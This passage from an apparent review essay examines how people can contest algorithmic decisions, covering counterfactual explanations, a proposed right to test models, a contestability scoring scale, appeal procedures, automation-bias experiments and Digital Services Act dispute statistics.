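They offer a proof that more evidence does not, on average, make decisions wrong more often, provided the decision-maker uses it perfectly. But this is true only if the decision threshold is 0.5. A threshold of 0.70 suits a bank that loses more on a bad loan than on a wrong refusal. Extra evidence would reduce that bank's losses from mistakes but could increase the number of mistakes. In practice, the bank has no model for most such evidence, so the applicant has to persuade a person and will naturally send only evidence that helps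 her case.

In their most unusual proposal, Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell applicants how much equally accurate models disagree about them. If a bank retrains its model from a different random starting point, the new model may be just as accurate overall but decide differently about a particular applicant. Suppose that 70 of 100 such models refuse her and 30 approve her. Either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong, depending on which decision is correct, so a randomly chosen model has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

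However, 30% is not the probability that the bank was wrong to refuse her. If refusal is correct, all 70 models that refuse her are right, including the one the bank used. The split shows that the bank's method gives no stable answer about her, which is a good reason for someone to look at her file but not in itself a reason to grant the loan.

These proposals rest on proofs and a reading of the GDPR, not on experiments testing whether the evidence helps anyone. Freiesleben and colleagues think people arguably already have rights to this evidence, because Article 22 lets them express their point of view and the right to an explanation could include what-if access. The CJEU has not gone that far, since it suggested counterfactuals that the company would provide.

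### Which complaints a counterfactual can support

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they require counterfactuals to provide only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn a decision. For simplicity, they assume that software decides alone.

Discrimination is the best case for giving people evidence against a decision. Suppose an employer's software would have offered Kenji an interview if he had been white and nothing else had changed. He then has grounds to object, even if one more year of experience would also have got him the interview. But an employer that chooses which explanation to give will probably mention his experience rather than his race.

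Checking one protected characteristic at a time can miss discrimination. A woman who is not white might still be rejected if only her race or only her sex were different, but accepted if she were a white man. With three protected characteristics there are 7 combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

Some counterfactuals help only people who have other evidence. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. He would have benefited from learning that a better score would have got him an interview, because reports from earlier jobs indicated that his condition had not affected his work. Another applicant with the same score and explanation might have no such reports.

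Counterfactuals are less useful when a generally accurate model misjudges an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whose risk of chronic fatigue is rated high by a hospital's software. He learns that he would not have got this rating if he weren't vegan. The model has presumably picked up a link between vegan diets and iron deficiency. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the link probably doesn't hold for him. He can use the explanation to argue against the rating, but only because he knows about diet, iron and his own disorder.

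Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. If a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income, she will notice the error only if the counterfactual happens to mention that ratio. It would be simpler for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is right.

Both papers distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse, find a single counterfactual inadequate, and support letting people query the model themselves. If the model didn't use Yaojun's diagnosis, the diagnosis is the sort of fact that Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, and he learned from the counterfactual that it mattered.

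The two proposals differ mainly about what the evidence must show. Freiesleben and colleagues want evidence that should reverse the decision, so they consider an error in a similar case too weak. Huang and Grote require only a serious possibility of error, which a strange counterfactual may establish. Freiesleben and colleagues also set discrimination aside, although counterfactuals are most powerful there, and they assume a bank that wants to lend to everyone who will repay. Huang and Grote expect organisations to have reasons to hide mistakes. That expectation fits a health insurer, which saves money when a patient accepts a wrong denial, better than a bank, which loses a good customer when it wrongly refuses a loan.

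Huang and Grote propose giving each person a limited number of queries and a case worker who knows the law, the statistics and the model. They leave open how much this should be allowed to cost.

### The right to test the system

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, develops a similar idea into a legal procedure called counterfactual interrogation. The affected person chooses the altered inputs, so the organisation can't pick only harmless ones.

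1. After a bad decision in which an algorithm played a material part, the person has 30 days to ask for access.
2. The organisation lets her test the version of the model that made the decision. If it hasn't kept that version, the law presumes in her favour.
3. She submits up to 50 altered versions of her data. For each one she sees the score, a confidence interval and her percentile rank, but not the model's internal workings.
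4. If a change that shouldn't matter makes a large difference, she can appeal. The organisation must then justify the difference to an independent adjudicator.

A difference is large enough if it reverses the outcome or moves her by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than 5 if she is within 10 points of the threshold. She can also appeal if at least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination.

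In Stewart's example, hiring software gives Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, a score of 0.42, but she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. Changing her name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon raises it to 0.58, and replacing the older technologies on her CV with newer ones raises it to 0.69.

The graduation year is good evidence of age discrimination, which is itself a ground for appeal, but it does not show that she deserved an interview. If the two versions of her CV deserve the same score, the wrong score could be 0.71, as in the counterexample above. The change of technologies is weaker evidence, because an employer may have good reason to want the newer ones. Stewart accepts that people will dispute which changes ought to be irrelevant. Regulators would list some irrelevant changes in advance, and adjudicators would decide about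 the rest.

The percentile test may also be too easy to meet. Stewart estimates that even with a limit of 20 points, about 8% of changes would justify a review. Someone who used all 50 queries would find about four such changes on average, whether or not the decision about her was wrong.

The refused borrower could use the procedure to show that the model would have approved her with the correct debt figure. If her data are accurate but the model's prediction is wrong, she will learn more about the model from 50 queries, but not whether she would repay.

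Stewart scales the right to the stakes:

| Use of the algorithm | What the person gets |
|---|---|
| Criminal justice, health care, employment, housing, credit | Full testing |
| Content moderation, insurance, education | Limited testing, or testing through a representative |
| Recommendations and advertising | Overall statistics only |

To show that evidence matters, Stewart reviewed 168 legal disputes over algorithms. People with at least partial evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, and those without any succeeded in 1 of 11. One researcher coded all the cases, and Stewart acknowledges that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases people bring. A strong case is more likely to win and to persuade a judge to order disclosure. The review also doesn't test interrogation, because the evidence came mostly through lawsuits, investigations and visible patterns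 in the results.

### Gaming, trade secrets, privacy and cost

One objection is that people would learn to trick the system. Stewart replies that 50 queries are enough to detect whether a model reacts to a given factor, but far too few to map a complex model. American civil rights groups have sent matched pairs of applicants to landlords since 1968, and this has not led to widespread gaming. For fraud detection and national security, licensed representatives or regulators would do the testing.

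The same reply is supposed to protect trade secrets, since the person sees only how the model behaves. This works for a model with hundreds of interacting inputs but not for a simple one. The applicant in the loan example could reconstruct the bank's formula from her own score and three queries, one for each input. That may not harm the bank if it checks applicants' income and debts, because they could then do little with the formula except pay off their debts.

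Organisations could also cheat by running a fairer model in the test than the one they use for real decisions. Stewart compares this to carmakers' emissions fraud and proposes unannounced audits, compulsory logs and penalties.

Stewart says little about privacy except that the test reveals no training data and nothing about other people. Huang and Grote take the problem more seriously, because someone who gets enough answers from a model may be able to infer sensitive information. The known protections work only if queries are limited, which also makes it harder for a person to find the evidence she needs.

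Stewart expects testing to cost a single-digit percentage of what a system costs to deploy, based on how rarely people use comparable rights. The 200 million Americans who use credit dispute about 8 million credit report entries a year, and each dispute costs $5 to $10 to handle. The estimate is a guess by analogy, and such low use also implies that most people who receive a wrong decision would never run a test. To make testing easier, Stewart proposes standard sets of changes that run automatically on request, plain-language reports and publicly funded testers.

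### Testing a medical image

Stewart includes health care among the uses with full testing rights, but the suggested changes are all to wording, such as replacing "anxiety" with "nervousness" in a list of symptoms. The man with the mole has a photograph, so he could not test the decision this way.

He could ask for an edited version in which the mole has, say, a more irregular border. Software can now make convincing edits of this kind. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) replaced parts of mammograms with artificial healthy tissue, and radiologists often gave both the edited and the real images middling marks for realism. But *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that it can be hard to tell whether such an image reveals how the classifier decides or only the tendencies of the image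 generator. A new result for the edited image also wouldn't show that the old one was wrong, because changing the border makes it a different mole.

A better test is to change the photograph but not the mole, since everyone can agree that a diagnosis shouldn't depend on the camera angle. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* (2021) found that repeat photographs of the same lesion led to inconsistent predictions about melanoma for 24 of 79 skin lesions (30%). *Exploring dermoscopic structures for melanoma lesions' classification* describes an experiment in which artificial changes such as rotating or zooming switched the result between melanoma and benign in 3.5% to 12.2% of cases. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* still treats differences in lighting, distance and camera as a major challenge.

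If the tool changed its answer to melanoma when the man turned the photograph of his mole on its side, he would have good reason to ask for a dermatologist. If the answer stayed the same, he would have learned little, because a model can be consistently wrong.

Nobody can check today whether the refused borrower would have repaid a loan she never got, but a biopsy can show whether his mole is cancerous, which is y in the notation above. Testing the software is therefore worth his time mainly if it gets him a biopsy that his doctor would otherwise refuse.

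### Scoring a system for contestability

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, assess whole systems instead of single decisions. Their Contestability Assessment Scale scores eight properties, each as a fraction of the maximum, and adds the weighted scores to give a total from 0 to 1.

They apply it to three examples. In the first, a hospital uses software to help read chest X-rays, and clinicians can challenge the output but patients can't. In the second, a bank automates loan decisions, and applicants can appeal online for free, though an appeal often takes more than 30 days.

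| Property | Weight | Chest X-rays | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Openness (who may contest) | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Traceability (logs) | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Adaptivity (learning from mistakes) | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Ease of contesting | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
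| Users' rating of explanations | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.551 | 0.513 |

The paper gives a total of 0.44 for the bank, but its figures add up to 0.513. It also gives 0.32 for the third example, a news site's recommendations, where the figures come to 0.376.

The hospital therefore scores higher than the bank, although its patients cannot contest decisions. This order depends on the judgement that the bank deserves fewer than two points for openness. The questionnaire gives two points if end users can contest decisions, as the bank's applicants can. With two points, the bank would score 0.573 and overtake the hospital. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the assessments are subjective.

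The weights are a more serious problem, because a system that nobody could contest would lose all the points for openness and ease but could still score 0.81. Moreira and colleagues recommend that the hospital create a formal appeal process and inform patients of their rights. In their revised scores, ease of contesting rises from 2 to 5 points, which adds 0.021 to the total, while switching to a model that is explainable by design would add 0.15.

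A high score therefore doesn't predict that anyone can win a challenge. Moreira and colleagues' formal definition of contestability includes the success rate of the group with the lowest rate, but the scale doesn't measure it. An organisation that publishes the outcomes of past challenges earns one point for ease, worth 0.007, even if every challenge failed.

The scale is more useful as a checklist, since anyone filling it in for the hospital would notice that patients have nowhere to appeal. To find out whether its scores also predict how contests turn out, researchers would have to compare them with the results of real contests. They would also have to account for people choosing which decisions to contest, as they do with Medicare Advantage appeals.

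## Proposed appeal procedures and the reliability of human reviewers

Moreira and colleagues advise their example hospital to create an appeal process for patients, but they don't design one. The hospital would have to decide who hears an appeal, how soon, and on what grounds a patient can win. The process won't help patients much if the person who hears the appeal simply trusts the software.

### Four kinds of procedure

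Recent American proposals for regulating AI have mostly relied on measures such as audits and impact assessments. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that individuals should also have a right to contest AI decisions. They model this right on due process, the principle that someone facing a serious decision should get notice of it and a fair hearing.

They classify existing procedures in two ways. A contestation rule sets out the steps and deadlines in advance, whereas a contestation standard only states that people may contest a decision and leaves the details to companies, regulators or courts. A law may also provide only a process, or it may add substantive rights that give people grounds for winning. Combining the two distinctions gives four types, which they illustrate with existing laws.

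| | Process only | Process and grounds for winning |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rule | US notice-and-takedown procedure for online copyright complaints | US Fair Credit Billing Act, on credit card charges |
| Broad standard | The GDPR's right to contest automated decisions | The EU's "right to be forgotten", on search results |

Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge her letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days. Meanwhile, she doesn't have to pay the disputed amount. The act lists what counts as a billing error, such as a charge for goods that never arrived, so both sides know what the dispute is about.

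The copyright procedure is just as detailed, but it doesn't require the website to decide who is right. The website takes down the material when a copyright owner complains. If the uploader objects, it restores the material after 10 to 14 working days unless the owner sues. By contrast, the right to be forgotten gives people grounds for removing a search result, such as the information no longer being relevant, but it left Google to work out a procedure and to weigh each request against the public's interest in the information.

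If the woman the letting company refused lives in Britain, she has only a standard. In Colorado, she would have more procedure but no grounds for appeal. A Medicare Advantage patient has both procedure and grounds.

Detailed rules are easier to use and enforce, but they work best when disputes are similar. A ninety-day wait is acceptable for someone disputing a card charge but too long for someone trying to rent a flat. A broad standard can adapt to the situation, but the organisation that fills in the details often has the most to lose from appeals. The grounds for appeal are probably the hardest part to write. For prospective tenants, lawmakers could start with a short list, such as wrong data or a failure to consider proof of savings, without requiring landlords to accept every applicant who would have paid the rent.

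### Separate appeal units and systems designed for contest

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) makes a more detailed proposal. A private company would have an appeal unit separate from the rest of the organisation, and a person who lost there could go to an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator. Deadlines would be short and public, and a company could not refuse an appeal by staying silent. Reviewers would be entitled to all the information they need, including material about the model where the decision depends on it, and would have to answer each substantial point. The company would also keep a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any rules it changed as a result.

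Abiri's aim is legitimacy, meaning that people believe an organisation has a right to the power it holds over them. Abiri draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily if they had a say and were given reasons they understood. This is a slightly awkward basis for a right to contest, because a polite and well-explained procedure could also persuade people to accept wrong decisions. Abiri recognises that appeals can become merely for show. To prevent this, the company should not be able to choose which cases the reviewers hear or withhold the record from them, and the reviewers' decisions must visibly lead to remedies.

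Other researchers want developers to build ways of contesting decisions into the software. Maoro and Geierhos (2025), in *Contestable AI for criminal intelligence analysis*, summarise a framework by Alfrink and colleagues with five features: safeguards against harmful behaviour, controls for correcting or overriding decisions, explanations, a channel for requesting human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. Maoro and Geierhos then build a prototype that extracts people, places and events from police reports. Its controls are mainly useful to investigators, so a man whom the software wrongly connects with a weapon would still depend on an investigator to notice the mistake.

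The legal scholar Marco Almada thinks people should be able to object before a system makes any decisions, while its developers are still choosing its data and purpose. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports that affected people may want to contest a system's goal, its data or the use of automation, as well as individual results. An appeal unit that can only confirm or reverse one refusal cannot address such objections.

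### Experiments on people who check AI

In 2022 the American scholar Ben Green published an influential critique of policies that rely on human oversight of government algorithms. Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. People follow bad advice and override good advice, and their presence makes a faulty tool look safe. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then provide evidence that its form of oversight works.

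Two of the older studies in this debate concern American courts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Green and Chen (2019) gave people a defendant's file with or without an algorithm's risk score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions. In Kentucky, however, Stevenson (2018) found that judges adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice. Oversight can therefore fail when people ignore correct advice, as well as when they defer to software.

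*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI, and the researchers had deliberately made that rating wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI's rating was correct | Correct when it was wrong |
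|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the advice was wrong. The comparison doesn't show how well they would have done without advice, so part of the gap may exist because correct ratings helped them. It also isn't clear that doctors defer to AI in particular. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, all the advice came from people, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had.

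Experts in other studies were less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't involved experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. Another three of the nine involved experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. Expertise seems to help, but hospitals can't rely on it, because the radiologists in the mammography experiment showed automation bias even though reading mammograms is part of their job.

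In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when they had a more favourable view of AI, and also when a correction took extra work. An appeal unit could easily create the same problem by letting reviewers uphold a refusal with one click but making them write a page to reverse it. They would then probably uphold too many refusals.

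Experiments also suggest some remedies. According to a summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people rely on AI less blindly if they must decide before seeing its answer. Explanations can make them rely on it more, but make them rely on it less when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A bank employee can quickly compare a recorded debt of €500 with a statement showing €150, but a heat map of a mole gives a dermatologist nothing as simple to check.

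The later evidence supports Green's demand for testing more than the view that people can't oversee software at all, because people miss many errors under some conditions and few under others. The legal test of meaningful involvement requires only a competent reviewer with authority to change the outcome, so it leaves out much of what determines whether she will notice a mistake.

### Why hearing an appeal is different

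These experiments studied people who work alongside software rather than those who hear appeals. An appeal reviewer already knows that somebody thinks the result is wrong, and she may have evidence that the software never had, such as the tenant's account of the years she spent with her mother. Both should make her less inclined to defer to the software. But she may also work for the organisation that made the decision and not want to embarrass her colleagues.

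Suppose 100 people appeal and 30 of them have received a wrong decision. If the reviewer recognises half of the mistakes, 15 of those 30 people win their appeals. The reviewer tells the other 15 that the software was right, and they may give up.

An organisation could test how well its reviewers catch mistakes by using the method of the mammography experiment. It would slip cases with known mistakes into their work and count how many they catch. It should also include correct decisions, because reviewers who reversed everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The test requires cases where the right answer is known, and these are easier to find for mole diagnoses than for loan refusals.

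Replacing the reviewer with another AI might not solve the problem. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports that AI agents reading medical images also responded differently to false findings depending on the supposed source.

### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The largest body of evidence on appeals comes from social media. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, a user can complain to a platform that removes her post, suspends her account or refuses to take down something she reported. Platforms often use software for the original decision, but Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and doesn't let platforms make them by automated means alone.

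*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions in this way and that platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million, so the reviews did not simply confirm the first decisions. The figure doesn't show how much of the reviewing people did, because staff can supervise a complaints system without looking at every post.

Human reviewers could probably look at most complaints. At one minute each, 165 million complaints would take about 860 full-time reviewers two years, which the largest platforms can afford. A minute may be enough to review a photograph, but not a nursing home patient's medical records.

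Users who are still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. These bodies must be impartial and charge users little or nothing (Hughes, 2026, *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*). Hughes runs one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, which checks whether a platform followed its own policies. For instance, Meta removed an artistic nude by a Czech photographer, who had blurred the nipples as Meta's rules require. The photographer complained, the Centre disagreed with the removal, and Meta restored the photograph.

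Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, over half of them eligible, and made about 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average.

| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Share of these against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
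| Refusal to remove content | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | Over 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Overall, the Centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it saw the content. Like the Medicare Advantage reversal rate, this is not a general error rate.

In the other 72% of its decisions, the Centre never saw the content, mostly because the platform didn't supply the post that had led it to suspend the user's account. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Without the content, the Centre rules for the user by default. This is a good rule in principle, since Stewart found that people who can't get evidence rarely win in court. But the Centre's decisions aren't binding, and a default decision gives a platform no new reason to think it made a mistake. Users write to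 the Centre every week to complain that the process has failed them.

Results from another body, User Rights, show how much a user's success depends on the platform. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, and in 72.1% of those where it reviewed the substance. Two of the paper's authors work for User Rights, and users can choose which body hears their dispute, which gives these bodies some reason to please users. The compliance figures are more informative. TikTok's handling of the content ended up matching the body's recommendation in about 90% of cases, and Meta's in about 13%. Users got what they wanted from TikTok 69% of the time and from Meta less than 7% of the time.

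An outside body that can only make recommendations therefore works well when the company is willing to follow them, but has little effect otherwise. Such a body can still save time. User Rights, for example, first sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider, and platforms changed their decision at this early stage in 35.8% of completed cases.

### Who appeals

A common objection is that appeals mostly help people who are confident, educated and have time to spare. Lyons and colleagues found a concern in public submissions on AI ethics in Australia that some people lack the ability or resources to contest decisions that significantly affect them (*Conceptualising Contestability*, 2021). Levesque (2024) describes a related inequality called "analog privilege", in which elites get human attention while software deals with everyone else. One example is content moderation,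 where platforms reserve some human review for a select few.

Making appeals free doesn't remove this advantage. Appeals Centre Europe charges users nothing, but its forms come in only seven languages, so someone who speaks only Romanian needs help to start an appeal.

Appeals can also leave the system unchanged, as when a Medicare Advantage insurer covers care for the few patients who appeal but keeps denying the same kind of care to everyone else.

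### Appeals on behalf of others

Submissions in Lyons and colleagues' study suggested that governments, lawyers and other groups should be able to contest decisions on behalf of the people affected.

Civil society groups already use the DSA in this way. The Slovak association digiQ has disputed platforms' decisions to leave up posts, mostly in Slovak, that attack Roma people, migrants and others. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 84% of the digiQ cases where it saw the content. Slovakia is among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person, even though the forms aren't available in Slovak. DigiQ's disputes may be part of the reason for the high rate.

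Together with a Polish and a Belgian group, digiQ brought more than 1,000 disputes that the Centre could review, and the platforms lost 68% of them. Although the groups had overcome the difficulty of complaining, they couldn't make the platforms comply, and the Centre knows of only a handful of cases in which a platform took the content down after losing.

They did get regulators' attention. The European Commission and the board of national regulators invited the Centre to contribute to a report on systemic risks, and the Centre sent them examples from the three groups. Under the DSA, one way a very large platform can reduce such risks is to carry out dispute bodies' decisions. A platform may find a single user easier to ignore than a regulator that has seen a pattern in a thousand cases and can impose fines.

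Courts offer another way to pool complaints. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that class actions will do much to determine whether AI rules succeed, because rules need someone to enforce them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) examines challenges that affected people and public interest groups brought jointly. They fought an algorithm in Arkansas that had cut disabled people's home care hours, and a system in the Netherlands that had helped officials accuse thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. In San Francisco, campaigners went further and won a preemptive ban on the city's use of facial recognition.

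Pooling works when the same fault affects many people. If the letting company's score penalises everyone who has cared for a relative, one case could settle the matter for all of them. But an applicant whom the software confused with somebody of the same name needs her own appeal.

### Using appeals to correct the system

A successful appeal can also help people who never complained. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use dispute bodies' reasoning to adjust the thresholds of their software, clarify their policies and retrain their moderators.

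Once a reviewer accepts that the woman's three-year gap doesn't indicate whether she will pay, the letting company could also search for everyone else it refused because of a similar gap and reopen their applications. This would answer much of the objection that appeals favour confident people, since one person's appeal would help applicants who were too busy or discouraged to write. Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor Colorado's act expressly requires a company to do this.

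However, appeals are a misleading guide to where the errors are. Suppose the company wrongly refuses 100 young professionals and 100 carers. If 20 of the professionals appeal and win, but only 2 of the carers do, the company will record ten times as many mistakes about professionals as about carers. Retraining the software on those records would mainly help the professionals, who were already better at getting their refusals reversed.

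The company can avoid this by also re-examining a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, much as the American inspector general did with Medicare Advantage denials. Almada recommends monitoring automated decisions and human corrections together with sensitive characteristics such as age or sex. This monitoring would also show whether reviewers reverse refusals more readily for some groups than for others.
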